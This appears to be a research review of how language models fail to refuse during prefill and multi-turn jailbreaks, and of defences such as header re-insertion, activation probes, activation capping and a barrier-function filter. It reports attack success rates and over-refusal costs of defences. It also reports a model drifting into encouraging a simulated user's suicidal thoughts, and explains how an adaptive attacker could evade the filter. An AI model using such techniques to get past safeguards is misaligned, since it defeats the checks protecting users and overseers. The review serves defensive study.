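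The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The self-review method prompts the model to classify its previous answer as harmful or not. MMLU consists of exam questions, and XSTest consists of safe questions that contain alarming words.

| Defence | Refused or stopped after 500 harmful tokens (AdvBench) | False refusals on MMLU | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
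| Mid-answer refusal training | 58.1% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-review | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Header re-insertion | 90.8% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe on the header | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Mid-answer refusal training helps a great deal at this depth, but the model still fails to refuse four in ten prefills. The training examples put refusals only within the first hundred tokens or so, and an attacker can always use a longer prefill. Further training can also undo much of the benefit. After 50 steps on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

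Self-review catches nearly everything, but it would annoy people with legitimate questions because it wrongly flagged a fifth of XSTest prompts. It also worked badly on models that reason at length before answering. The false refusals in the table are not fully comparable because the first two rows appear to include the model's own refusals, while the others appear to include only the times an added check fired. Gemma itself refused 14.0% of XSTest prompts, and those refusals would presumably remain whichever check an operator added.

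The probe is also fast, checking an answer of any length in about 25 milliseconds, because the software reuses activations it has already stored. A separate guard model has to reread the text, which takes close to half a second for 10,000 tokens.

### The same state, lost and recoverable

When Gemma-2-9B's answer already contains 500 harmful tokens and nobody intervenes, 0.4% of continuations contain a refusal within the next 50 tokens. Someone who saw only these runs would conclude that the model had passed some internal threshold and could no longer refuse.

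The probe gives a reason to doubt that. Its accuracy means that the activations at an inserted header differ clearly between harmful and harmless answers, so the state still contains the information that something is wrong, but the model makes little use of it while continuing the answer. An example with Gemma-2 also supports this. Internal features associated with refusing were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted header.

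Recovery requires both readable information and a way for the defender to change what the model writes, such as header re-insertion. With the same weights and the same 500 harmful tokens, adding the header's few tokens raises refusals from 0.4% to 90.8%. Recovery at this point therefore depends on whether the defender intervenes, and inserting text is usually enough.

Whether a conversation counts as recoverable depends on how likely the model must be to refuse. If the threshold is a 95% chance, self-review and the probe meet it on Gemma, but header re-insertion does not. On Claude Sonnet 4, header re-insertion meets it at 500 tokens. The result can also depend on the requests, since header re-insertion worked on only 79.2% of the prefills from another set, HEx-PHI.

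These percentages are averages over many requests, so they cannot show whether resampling would rescue any particular answer.

For some models, detecting a harmful answer from the internal state was much easier than changing the model's behaviour. Header re-insertion did relatively poorly on a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, yet the probe still caught nearly all its harmful prefills. Halting that model can therefore prevent the rest of a harmful answer in many cases where inserting a header can't.

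Prefills are unusual because the attacker writes the harmful beginning of the answer. If the model refuses right after a 500-token prefill, it has told the attacker nothing new. If the model wrote those 500 tokens itself, the user may already have read them, and the refusal could come after the information that enables harm.

### Reasons to be careful with these experiments

The most obvious objection is that the model did not write the text it failed to recover from. A well-trained model might almost never produce those 500 tokens, in which case the experiment describes states that ordinary conversations don't reach. Recovery might also be easier or harder when the model has written the text itself.

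Late refusals also appear to be rare when models write the whole answer themselves, without a prefill. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports where refusals occurred in 800 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to various attacks. The model refused within the first five tokens in 478 answers and later in only two, or 0.6% of the 322 that did not open with a refusal. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it was 2 answers out of 359. Some of the other answers may have been harmless, so these figures don't give the rate of harmful answers.

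The probe could partly have learned to recognise the style of a jailbroken GPT model, which produced both its harmful training examples and the prefills in the main test. Tests with other attacks reduce this concern, because in those the target model wrote the harmful text. On AdvBench requests, four automated attacks succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 76.5% of the time on average. This rate fell to 19.5% with header re-insertion and 2.0% with the probe. On a Mistral model, the success rate was 60.0% with header re-insertion and 2.0% with the probe.

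The 50-token window is short for answers that run to thousands of tokens. If each stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 0.4% chance of containing a refusal, about 21% of answers would contain one within the next 3,000 tokens. Models that almost never refuse within the window may therefore refuse more often over a whole answer. Still, refusal rates were close to zero at every large depth the team tested, with no sign that models start to recover later. The rare refusals may also come too late to matter.

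Keyword matching is a bigger problem, because it counts a model that drifts into vague or harmless text without saying "I cannot" as a failure. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored the same kind of experiment in two ways in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. With 6-token prefills on Llama-3.1-8B, a keyword rule counted 73.1% of the attacks as successes, while a judge model counted 22.9%. On Falcon-7B, an older model, the two methods gave 92.7% and 86.7%. For some models, then, far fewer responses are harmful than a very low refusal rate suggests. Keyword matching can also miscount recoveries, since "cannot" near the start of a lookahead doesn't guarantee that the rest would have been safe.

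An attacker who knows about a defence can also try to get round it. The four automated attacks that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used all predate their defence, and none specifically targets the header or the probe. Fine-tuning may also weaken the internal signal. After the team fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions, one of the attacks succeeded against the probe up to 50% of the time, compared with 2% before. The probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills after the same kind of fine-tuning, so a defence that passes the prefill test can still fail against an attack in the user's message.

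### Warning the model in advance

An operator could also try to prepare the model before the conversation starts. Xue and colleagues add example exchanges to the context, showing the assistant beginning to comply, then saying "however" and refusing. This is meant to get the model to do the same when an attacker has written the opening words of its answer.

On AdvBench with 6-token prefills, this worked well for several models. Attack success, as scored by the judge model, fell from 86.7% to 0.2% on Falcon-7B and from 92.5% to 15.0% on Vicuna-7B. Examples of plain refusals were much less effective, leaving Vicuna at 93.7%. This makes sense because a plain refusal only shows the model how to begin an answer, and the attacker has already begun it.

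The defence has serious limits. It reduced the attack's success rate on one Mistral model only from 95.4% to 63.1%, and it barely helped Vicuna on a broader set of requests. When the team combined the prefill with other published jailbreaks on a third set, the success rate against Vicuna rose from 10% to between 72% and 78%. The examples also made models refuse harmless questions, and larger models did so as much as small ones.

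The operator has to choose these examples before seeing the attack, but a header that the software inserts every 100 tokens comes after the harmful text, so the model can respond to what it has already written.

### Prefills at the end of 2026

In mid-2025, Anthropic still recommended prefills to its customers as a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions, enforcing a format or staying in character during role-play, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Its newer models no longer accept them, starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Prompting best practices*. The same rule applies to the company's latest models, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

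Anthropic presents the rule against prefills mainly as a convenience, saying that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It mentions on the same page that customers used prefills to avoid needless refusals. The rule removes the simplest way to make Claude's reply begin with harmful text. However, older models still accept prefills, and the rule doesn't cover assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation.

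The rule also stops defenders from using the Claude Sonnet 4 workaround on the newer models. That workaround relied on a request that ended with an assistant message to insert a header, and the newer models reject such requests. Anthropic could still insert headers on its own servers.

Current products can interrupt answers that have already begun. Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.2, and the software reports a declined request to the developer as a refusal. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous version, explains that the charge for a refused request depends partly on whether output had started, so a refusal can evidently arrive partway through an answer. Because a late refusal in such a product may come from a classifier rather than the model, it shows that the answer was halted but not whether the model would have stopped on its own.

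Developers can have another Claude model retry most declined requests. If they do, the interruption ends the first model's answer but the conversation continues, and the outcome depends on how the second model responds.

None of this protects models with public weights. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 of them and found all were vulnerable. Larger models were generally no safer, and some reasoning models were only somewhat more resistant. The highest reported success rates count a request as successful if any of 115 attempts worked, so these rates describe a persistent attacker's chances better than the chance of success from any single conversation state.

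Anyone running such a model can also leave out the header and the probe, as Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge, so the only defences that come with the weights are those added by training.

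## Recovery between turns of a long conversation

Each new turn gives a model another chance to refuse. The software adds an assistant header after every user message, and inserting this header partway through a harmful answer often made the model refuse. But a model that refuses to forge a doctor's note at turn one may still do it at turn six.

The earlier turns may have left the model less likely to refuse, or the employee may have tried six times and succeeded by chance on the sixth. A defender needs to know which happened, because deleting the history would help in the first case but do little in the second.

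### How refusal fades inside the model

Researchers can estimate how close a model is to refusing from its activations. They average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference $r$ is the refusal direction, and the projection of the current activations $h$ onto it is

$$p=\frac{h^\top r}{\lVert r\rVert},\qquad r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

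A model usually refuses when $p$ is large. Arditi and others found in 2024 that suppressing this direction stops a model from refusing, so the direction seems to be part of the cause.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tracked the projection in Llama-3-8B during multi-turn attacks. In the last layer, the projection was 2.35 for a harmful request made directly. During an attack, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.0081 after the third.

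They interpret this as a steady drift that carries the model "deterministically" away from refusal, but 94% of the fall had happened by the end of turn one. The 2.35 also comes from a different message, the blunt request, so most of the gap may reflect how the two conversations opened. Only the small decline from 0.13 to −0.0081 happened between turns of the same conversation.

A projection near zero doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to refuse, either. Li and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce little refusal activity. An attack can also succeed without bringing the projection down to zero. Two other attacks left it substantially positive but succeeded on 79.0% and 85.5% of one set of harmful requests to the same model.

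### Changing the history

Li and colleagues also tested whether the conversation history matters by removing it. With it, their attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 94.0% of the requests in a standard set. When the model saw each message without the earlier ones, the success rate dropped by 25.5%, the largest effect of any component they removed. The attack still succeeded on about 70% of requests, whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. Most of the successes evidently did not need the accumulated history, although Li and colleagues conclude that the collapse "fundamentally relies" on it.

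A second set of tests kept the final question fixed and changed what came before it. The table lists each change with the closest measure a defender could take.

| Change to the history | Effect on compliance with the final question | Nearest intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the earlier parts | Substantially lower | None that is practical |
| Cut each part to 30% or 50% of its length | Lower | Trimming the history |
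| Keep only the last part | Lower | Deleting old turns |
| Keep only the last two parts | Lower still | Deleting fewer old turns |
| Insert a refusal | Lower, especially when it comes late | Inserting text |
| Replace the opening part with a refusal | Among the largest reductions | Rewriting the history |

The shuffling result is good evidence that the history does more than supply information, because only the order of the content changed. But shuffling also makes a conversation less coherent, and an incoherent request may be easier to refuse. The result for the last two parts is odd, because if compliance simply built up from turn to turn, keeping more of the history should have produced more compliance. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle turns become noise once the opening is removed.

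Replacing the opening with a refusal also removes the original opening. Inserting a refusal near the end is a cleaner test because it leaves everything else in place. It also matters more for recovery. If the earlier turns had locked the model into compliance, a late refusal should have had the least effect, but it had one of the largest.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the word "deterministically", because a model has not passed a point of no return if the attacker must keep working to stop it from returning to refusal. The attack uses two mechanisms to keep the conversation on course, and disabling each one separately lowered the failure rate by 14.7% and 19.7%. Without one of them, conversations frequently fell back into refusal. Under the other attacks in the comparison, the model's internal state kept returning towards refusal.

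"Deterministic" could at most describe a conversation in which a skilled attacker keeps going and nobody intervenes. In control theory terms, that conversation is in the uncontrolled tube. Inserting refusals is an intervention, and it made the model less likely to comply with the same final question. But these tests don't establish that a defender could return the model to refusal reliably enough to meet a 95% standard.

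The conversation history can also keep a model refusing, because a refusal in the context makes another one more likely. The model is therefore more likely to repeat whichever it gave first, a refusal or a concession.

### Gradual drift and sudden change

Some of the evidence shows what looks like a sudden change partway through a conversation. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations of 3 to 10 turns in English and Chinese, using a judge model to score each answer from 1 to 10. The paper plots the scores turn by turn for one type of attack. They fluctuated over the first three turns and dropped markedly after turn four.

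However, the earlier answers in these conversations came from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, not from the tested models, and human annotators had written the user's side in advance. The drop therefore can't come from a model building on its own concessions, although reading another model's concessions could have a similar effect. The annotators were also steering the conversations towards harm, so the fifth question was probably more harmful than the second. Some conversations ended after three or four turns, so the later scores cover only the longer ones.

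Even a real drop at turn four would not require a sudden change inside the model. Take the log-odds of refusing, which are the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. In this invented example, they fall by the same amount every turn, and a reminder always adds 6:

| Turn | Log-odds of refusing | Chance of refusing | Chance of refusing after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
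| 1 | 5 | 99.3% | Above 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.3% | Above 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | −3 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 6 | −5 | 0.7% | 73.1% |

The drift inside the model is steady, but the chance of refusing stays high for two turns and then drops sharply. The reminder still works at turn five, when the model almost never refuses without it. By the 95% standard, the point of no return for this reminder is turn six, although the model shows no distinct internal change at that turn. A stronger reminder would move that point to a later turn.

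An average can also decline smoothly when every conversation collapses suddenly, if the collapses happen at different turns. The falling share of safe answers that Salmani and Lewis measured over 51 answers is compatible with either sudden collapse or gradual decline in individual conversations.

Recovery depends on whether the change reverses when its cause goes away. A system that stays in its new condition after the pressure stops shows hysteresis. A researcher could test for this by having the employee drop the subject at turn five, chat about lunch for three turns and then ask for the note again. The model has recovered if it refuses as readily as it did at the start. If it complies at once, the earlier turns are still affecting it.

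In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took five successful attack conversations and kept the final harmful answer fixed while varying how many of the preceding turns the model could see. A classifier trained on single-message examples, on which it was more than 99% accurate, then labelled the model's activations at each token of that answer as harmful or harmless.

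The classifier usually labelled many more tokens as harmful when given only the last exchange than when given the full conversation. In most cases, the largest drop came when the team added one earlier exchange. The team added exchanges backwards from the end, so this was the second-to-last exchange, not the second turn of the conversation. This suggests that the exchange just before the harmful answer accounts for much of the earlier context's effect on the classifier. If so, a defender who deletes only the oldest turns might achieve little.

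The form of the history mattered less than its content. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, the classifier's labels barely changed, so the model doesn't seem to give special weight to answers marked as its own. Hiding the model's earlier answers made the final answer look more harmful in some cases and changed little in others. These results come from five handmade conversations and two versions of one small model, and the classifier may have been responding to some other difference between long conversations and single messages.

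*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found evidence that a model's activations still distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones late in an attack. If the final answer instead looked harmless in the activations, the model might have lost track of what it was doing, which would make recovery harder. The paper studied three small open models under three kinds of attack and tested how well a single direction in the activations separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation improved as the conversations went on and was best when the model was given the full history. The direction for harmfulness was only weakly aligned with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

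Bullwinkel's classifier was trained on single messages and applied to the model's answer, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's message and learned their best direction from whole conversations. A detector trained on single messages can apparently fail even when the activations still contain the information it needs. Later requests may also have been more openly harmful, which would make them easier to separate from harmless ones. Neither study tested the effect of changing the activations, so neither can show that a model could use this information to recover. But their results make it less likely that a compliant model has simply stopped representing the request as harmful.

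### More turns or more attempts

A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, which raises the chance of at least one success even without any drift.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attack success depends on the number of attempts. It ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions per request, then with at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the tighter limits cut one attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% and another's from 56.6% to 31.8%. A third stayed at about 24%, and a fourth fell only from 71.1% to 65.4%.

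Under tighter limits on the number of attempts, success fell most for attacks that relied on backtracking or on switching to a new approach after a failure. The two attacks whose success barely changed both escalate gradually within a conversation. So repeated attempts explain a good part of the success of some attacks and very little of the success of others. But even the tighter limits allowed ten tries, so the remaining successes are not necessarily due to drift.

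To separate the two explanations, researchers need to hold the message fixed and change only what comes before it. If $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation before it, the effect of the history is

$$\Delta_t=P(\text{harmful answer}\mid h_{t-1},q_t)-P(\text{harmful answer}\mid q_t)$$

The value of $\Delta_t$ is zero at every turn if more turns only mean more attempts, but it is positive and probably grows if the conversation weakens the model's resistance.

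One complication is that a message such as "now add the letterhead" means nothing by itself. The model would fail to produce the note because it lacked the information, and the comparison would wrongly credit the difference to drift. Husieva and Alvarez used four contexts that would help with this:

| What the model sees before answering | What a high rate of harmful answers would suggest |
|---|---|
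| The full conversation | The attack works, for whatever reason |
| The last message alone | The wording is enough, and earlier turns mainly gave the attacker practice |
| The harmful request after harmless filler of the same length | Length alone weakens refusal |
| The full conversation packed into one message | The content matters, but the back-and-forth doesn't |

They used these contexts to study activations. Counting harmful answers in the same four contexts would separate drift from repeated attempts fairly cleanly.

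Parts of this experiment have already been run. When Li and colleagues removed the history, roughly three quarters of the successes remained. For that attack on that model, the wording of the messages and the number of tries seem to explain more of the successes than the accumulated history does. The share that depends on history could be even smaller, since some messages probably lost their meaning without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their conversations generally still worked when packed into one message. But *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that prompts with identical content can have different outcomes when structured differently, so splitting the content into turns may matter for some attacks.

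Both explanations are probably partly right, and they call for different defences. Limiting retries helps against an attacker who relies on luck, but a defender has to change the context to counter drift.

### Wrong turns without an attacker

Models can also fail to recover in conversations without adversarial pressure. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations in which the user's instructions were incomplete at first and became clear over several turns. Across six kinds of writing task, 15 models did 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

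Most of that loss was in reliability. The models' best runs were still nearly as good, but their results were much less consistent. Resampling a bad turn might therefore help some of these conversations recover, provided the turn hasn't already become part of the context.

"Do not recover" here means that models don't recover without help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing such conversations, notes that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix a mistake once someone tells them where it is. It also cites work in which removing all the model's earlier answers sometimes did not harm the conversation. If that holds more widely, a defender could delete the model's concessions and keep the user's messages, which would lose less of the conversation than starting over.

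Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misread what the user wants, not because they lose the ability to do the task. Their method for correcting these misreadings significantly reduced the loss in performance, so a state that had looked unrecoverable was recoverable with a better intervention.

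These users wanted the model to succeed, so they would welcome a correction, whereas an attacker would argue with it. A reminder that works in an ordinary conversation may therefore stop working after a turn or two in a hostile one. The ordinary cases still show that a model can persist in an early mistake even when nobody pushes it to.

### Drifting out of character

Training gives a chatbot a default character, a helpful and fairly cautious assistant. Over a long conversation, the model can stop behaving like that character, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

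In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's default activations, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model whose activations are far along this axis behaves like the usual assistant, and shifting them in the opposite direction makes the model more likely to take on another character.

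Coding and how-to questions kept the models in character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature reliably drew them out of it. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The simulated user was not attempting a jailbreak, but the outcome clearly counts as a failure.

Their remedy, activation capping, is a form of steering that acts only when the model has drifted too far. With $v$ as the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the edge of the normal range, it amounts to

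$$h' = h+\max(0,\ \tau-h^\top v)\,v$$

Capping changes the activation $h$ only when its projection $h^\top v$ onto the direction $v$ falls below the threshold $\tau$. It then adds just enough of $v$ to bring the projection back to $\tau$. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable, and that it also helped against jailbreaks that rely on changing the model's character. Capping leaves the earlier conversation in the context, so text that made the model drift need not lead to harm once the defender can steer the model's activations.

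*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found drift even in long coding sessions. This seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models in character, but these sessions were much longer, with some measurements running to 1,500 steps, and the drift showed mainly in how the models wrote and described themselves. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed.

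The same study compared two ways of reversing a model's drift. Compacting the context, which replaces the earlier turns with a summary, did not reliably reset the drift. A single anchoring message largely restored the usual assistant style. This is surprising if the history sustains the drift, since compaction removes most of the history and the anchoring message removes none. The summary may carry the drifted style forward, so a defender who deletes old turns should check what replaces them.

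A model can return to the assistant's usual style and still comply with harmful requests. For example, it can forge a doctor's note in a professional tone.

### Results for newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small. The attack by Li and colleagues succeeded on 94.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 74.0% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both models are now old.

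GPT-5, released in 2025, was the most resistant of the four models on which MT-JailBench compared all five attacks in detail. With the tighter limits, and counting a success only when three judges agreed, the attacks succeeded on 7.6–25.2% of requests to GPT-5 and 18.9–45.9% of requests to Llama-3-8B. With the looser limits, one attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% according to the attack's own judge, but 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Zhang, Wei and colleagues caution that results for commercial models may reflect safeguards around the model as well as the model itself.

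Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to cover new kinds of attack and found overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6. It also rated Claude Opus 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on multi-turn behaviour. Its September 2026 card reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This suggests that a model can get worse at handling single requests without getting worse in longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 is no longer the latest version; *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

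*Section 8*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a larger change. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. The notes link the improvement to updated graders, so some of it may come from the change in scoring.

Scores like these measure how often a model behaves well over a conversation. Two models could both score 94% even if one always returned to safe answers after a lapse and the other never did. To tell them apart, a tester would have to continue the failed conversations with and without an intervention. Anthropic's September card includes one similar comparison, but it is about prevention, not recovery. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful situations better on claude.ai, where the company's safety instructions come before the user's first message, than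 it did without those instructions.

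## Learned estimates of where the boundary lies

A researcher can restore a conversation and run it a hundred times, but an operator has to decide about each live message almost immediately. Several teams have therefore trained small networks to estimate how close a conversation is to harm. Some describe their results in terms from control theory, such as safe sets or inevitable failures. Whether these estimates are informative about recovery depends on what the teams trained the networks to predict and how they assumed the defender would act.

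### A barrier function for conversations

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a filter that checks each user message before it reaches the model and can block it. The filter relies on a barrier function, which gives every state a number whose sign shows whether the state is in a safe set. The function must also satisfy conditions that keep the system in that set once it is there. Hu and colleagues call theirs a neural barrier function because neural networks compute it.

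The filter first turns the user's message at turn $k$ into a sentence embedding $u_k$, a list of 768 numbers. A small network $f$ uses it to update a running state $x_k$, and another network $g$ predicts the embedding $z_k$ of the model's answer:

$$x_k=f(x_{k-1},u_k),\qquad z_k\approx g(x_k,u_k),\qquad x_0=0$$

The dialogue dynamics are learned by training the predictions to be close to the embeddings of real answers, so $x_k$ summarises whatever in the user's messages helps to predict the next answer. The state is not computed from the model's actual answers. If the employee sends the same five messages in two conversations, $x_5$ is the same in both, even if the model refused throughout one and complied throughout the other.

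A third network, the safety predictor, estimates how a judge would score the coming answer from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. Its output is

$$h(x_{k-1},u_k)=P(5)-\max_{y\in\{1,2,3,4\}}P(y)$$

A positive value means a 5 is more likely than any single safe score. With five possible scores, this can happen when $P(5)$ is only slightly above 20%.

The barrier function considers the worst message the user could send next:

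$$\phi_k(x)=\max_{u\in U_{k-1}}h(x,u)+\eta$$

Here $U_{k-1}$ contains all reasonable next messages given the conversation so far, and $\eta$ is a safety margin that the operator can raise. If $\phi_k(x_{k-1})$ is negative, the predictor expects every reasonable next message to get a safe answer. To stay safe over the whole conversation, the system has to meet two conditions at every turn:

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1})<0\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{u\in U_{k-1}}\phi_{k+1}\big(f(x_{k-1},u)\big)<0$$

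So no next message may succeed, and none may lead to a state from which the message after it could succeed.

Hu and colleagues call an answer "safe but non-invariant" if it is harmless itself but some next query would succeed after it. A judge would miss this kind of answer. For example, a model's explanation of how clinics word their sick notes is safe but non-invariant if the model would then fill in a complete note for an employee who asked in the right way.

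Hu and colleagues write that the answer to such a query will "inevitably" be unsafe. But only the attacker has a choice in this definition, because the model responds as usual. The states it describes therefore belong to the uncontrolled tube for a worst-case attacker, which is the set of states from which harm follows if nobody intervenes. The filter can intervene and prevent the harm by blocking the query.

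### A conversation about heist films

One of the published test conversations shows the difference. The attacker wanted instructions for robbing a bank and began by asking about films.

| Turn | Subject of the message | Predictor's score | Judge's score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why people like heist films | −0.5567 | 1 |
| 2 | Famous examples | −0.6227 | 1 |
| 3 | How the characters plan | −0.0010 | 2 |
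| 4 | How they get away | −0.0011 | 3 |
| 5 | What goes wrong for them | −0.2174 | 2 |
| 6 | A plan for a heist | 0.0002 | 5 |

The score crosses zero only at turn six, on the message that gets the harmful answer. When the filter blocked that message, the attacker asked for an example from a film instead. The new message scored −0.0009, and the judge gave the answer a 3.

By the paper's definition, the conversation had left the safe set before turn six, because after turn five there was a message that would succeed. The score of −0.2174 at turn five did not reflect this. The filter computes $h$ for the message that has arrived, and Hu and colleagues say that in practice they don't search for the worst message the user could send. The working filter therefore evaluates individual messages, although the theory is about states. The state after turn five was also recoverable, since blocking one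 message was enough to get a safe answer at turn six.

In two other published conversations, the warning came one turn before the judge gave an answer a 5. The score crossed zero at turn three of a conversation about smuggling and at turn two of one about laboratory leaks.

Many of the scores are very close to zero, so small changes to the margin matter. The stricter setting that Hu and colleagues tested, $\eta=0.001$, would also have blocked the replacement message at turn six. The score for the turn-three message about how film characters plan is at that threshold after rounding.

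### The price of a stricter threshold

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 harmful requests with three families of multi-turn attack. These are the results for GPT-4o, along with its score on the exam questions in MMLU:

| | No filter | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeds | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| Crescendo succeeds | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| Opposite-day succeeds | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
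| MMLU score | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

With the margin at zero, the filter barely helps against two of the three attacks. The stricter setting works much better but also blocks many ordinary questions, which lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 66.0% to 46.7%. The test counted a blocked question as a wrong answer, so the filter must have blocked about 29% of the questions the model would have got right.

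Oddly, the same setting raised Llama's refusals on XSTest, the safe questions with alarming words, only from 7.8% to 9.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss on MMLU to unfamiliar general knowledge presented without context. If so, a message can score near zero because it is unlike the training data, whether or not it is dangerous. Hu and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.0005 as a compromise.

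The filter was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5, but it transfers to other models. On GPT-5, it cut the success rates of the three attacks from 32.5–35.5% to 4.0–15.0%, while refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 12.2%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo's success rate fell only from 37.0% to 30.0%.

### What the certificate covers

Hu and colleagues prove that if the two conditions hold at every turn, no reasonable series of messages will jailbreak the model. They call this result, their main theorem, an invariant safety certificate. The proof seems mathematically sound, but it is about the learned networks, and it applies to a real conversation only if several assumptions hold.

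Nobody can check the conditions for every reasonable message, so a corollary assumes that each recorded attack message was the worst possible one, both for its own turn and for the next. Checking the scores of the recorded messages is then enough. Attack programs find messages that work, but there is no reason to think they find the worst ones, so the guarantee may not cover an attacker who words a request differently.

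The proof also treats a prediction of "safe" as certain. Suppose the predictor gives a 49% chance of a 5 and a 51% chance of a 1. Then $h$ is −0.02, and the turn passes at either threshold in the table, even though the model would produce a harmful answer about half the time. Such a state would fail a 95% standard.

The theorem also holds only if the learned state follows the real conversation. Hu and colleagues assume that, for a given series of user messages, the embeddings stay the same from one run of the model to the next. But models sample their answers, and an inserted refusal can change the later conversation. A state built only from the user's messages would not capture either effect.

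In practice the guarantee clearly doesn't hold for GPT-4o, since Crescendo still succeeded on 26% of requests at the stricter setting.

Training the barrier function requires examples of states on each side of the boundary, but nobody knows at which turn each recorded attack became unstoppable. Hu and colleagues therefore set the cutoff by hand. They treat the last three turns as past the boundary, and for the earlier turns they penalise any prediction that the next message will succeed.

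They picked three turns because that mostly gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness. For GPT-3.5 with $\eta=0$, ActorAttack succeeded 44.5% of the time when they treated two turns as lost, 13.5% with three and 19.5% with four. This is a sensible way to tune a filter, but it can't be used to find how many turns before the harm the real boundary lies, because they set that number by assumption.

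Hu and colleagues also tried an attack that adapts to the filter. It generated three candidate messages at each turn and sent the one with the highest barrier score. Crescendo's success against the filtered GPT-3.5 rose from 43.0% to 43.5%, a difference of one request out of 200. This is a weak test, because the filter is most likely to block the highest-scoring messages. Someone trying to get past the filter would pick the lowest-scoring message that still advanced the attack.

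### The barrier function in TRACE's comparison

Miah and colleagues used the released barrier function as a baseline for TRACE, their defence that trains the model to reason about the whole conversation before it answers. They ran seven attacks on 120 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | No defence | Barrier function | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
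| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

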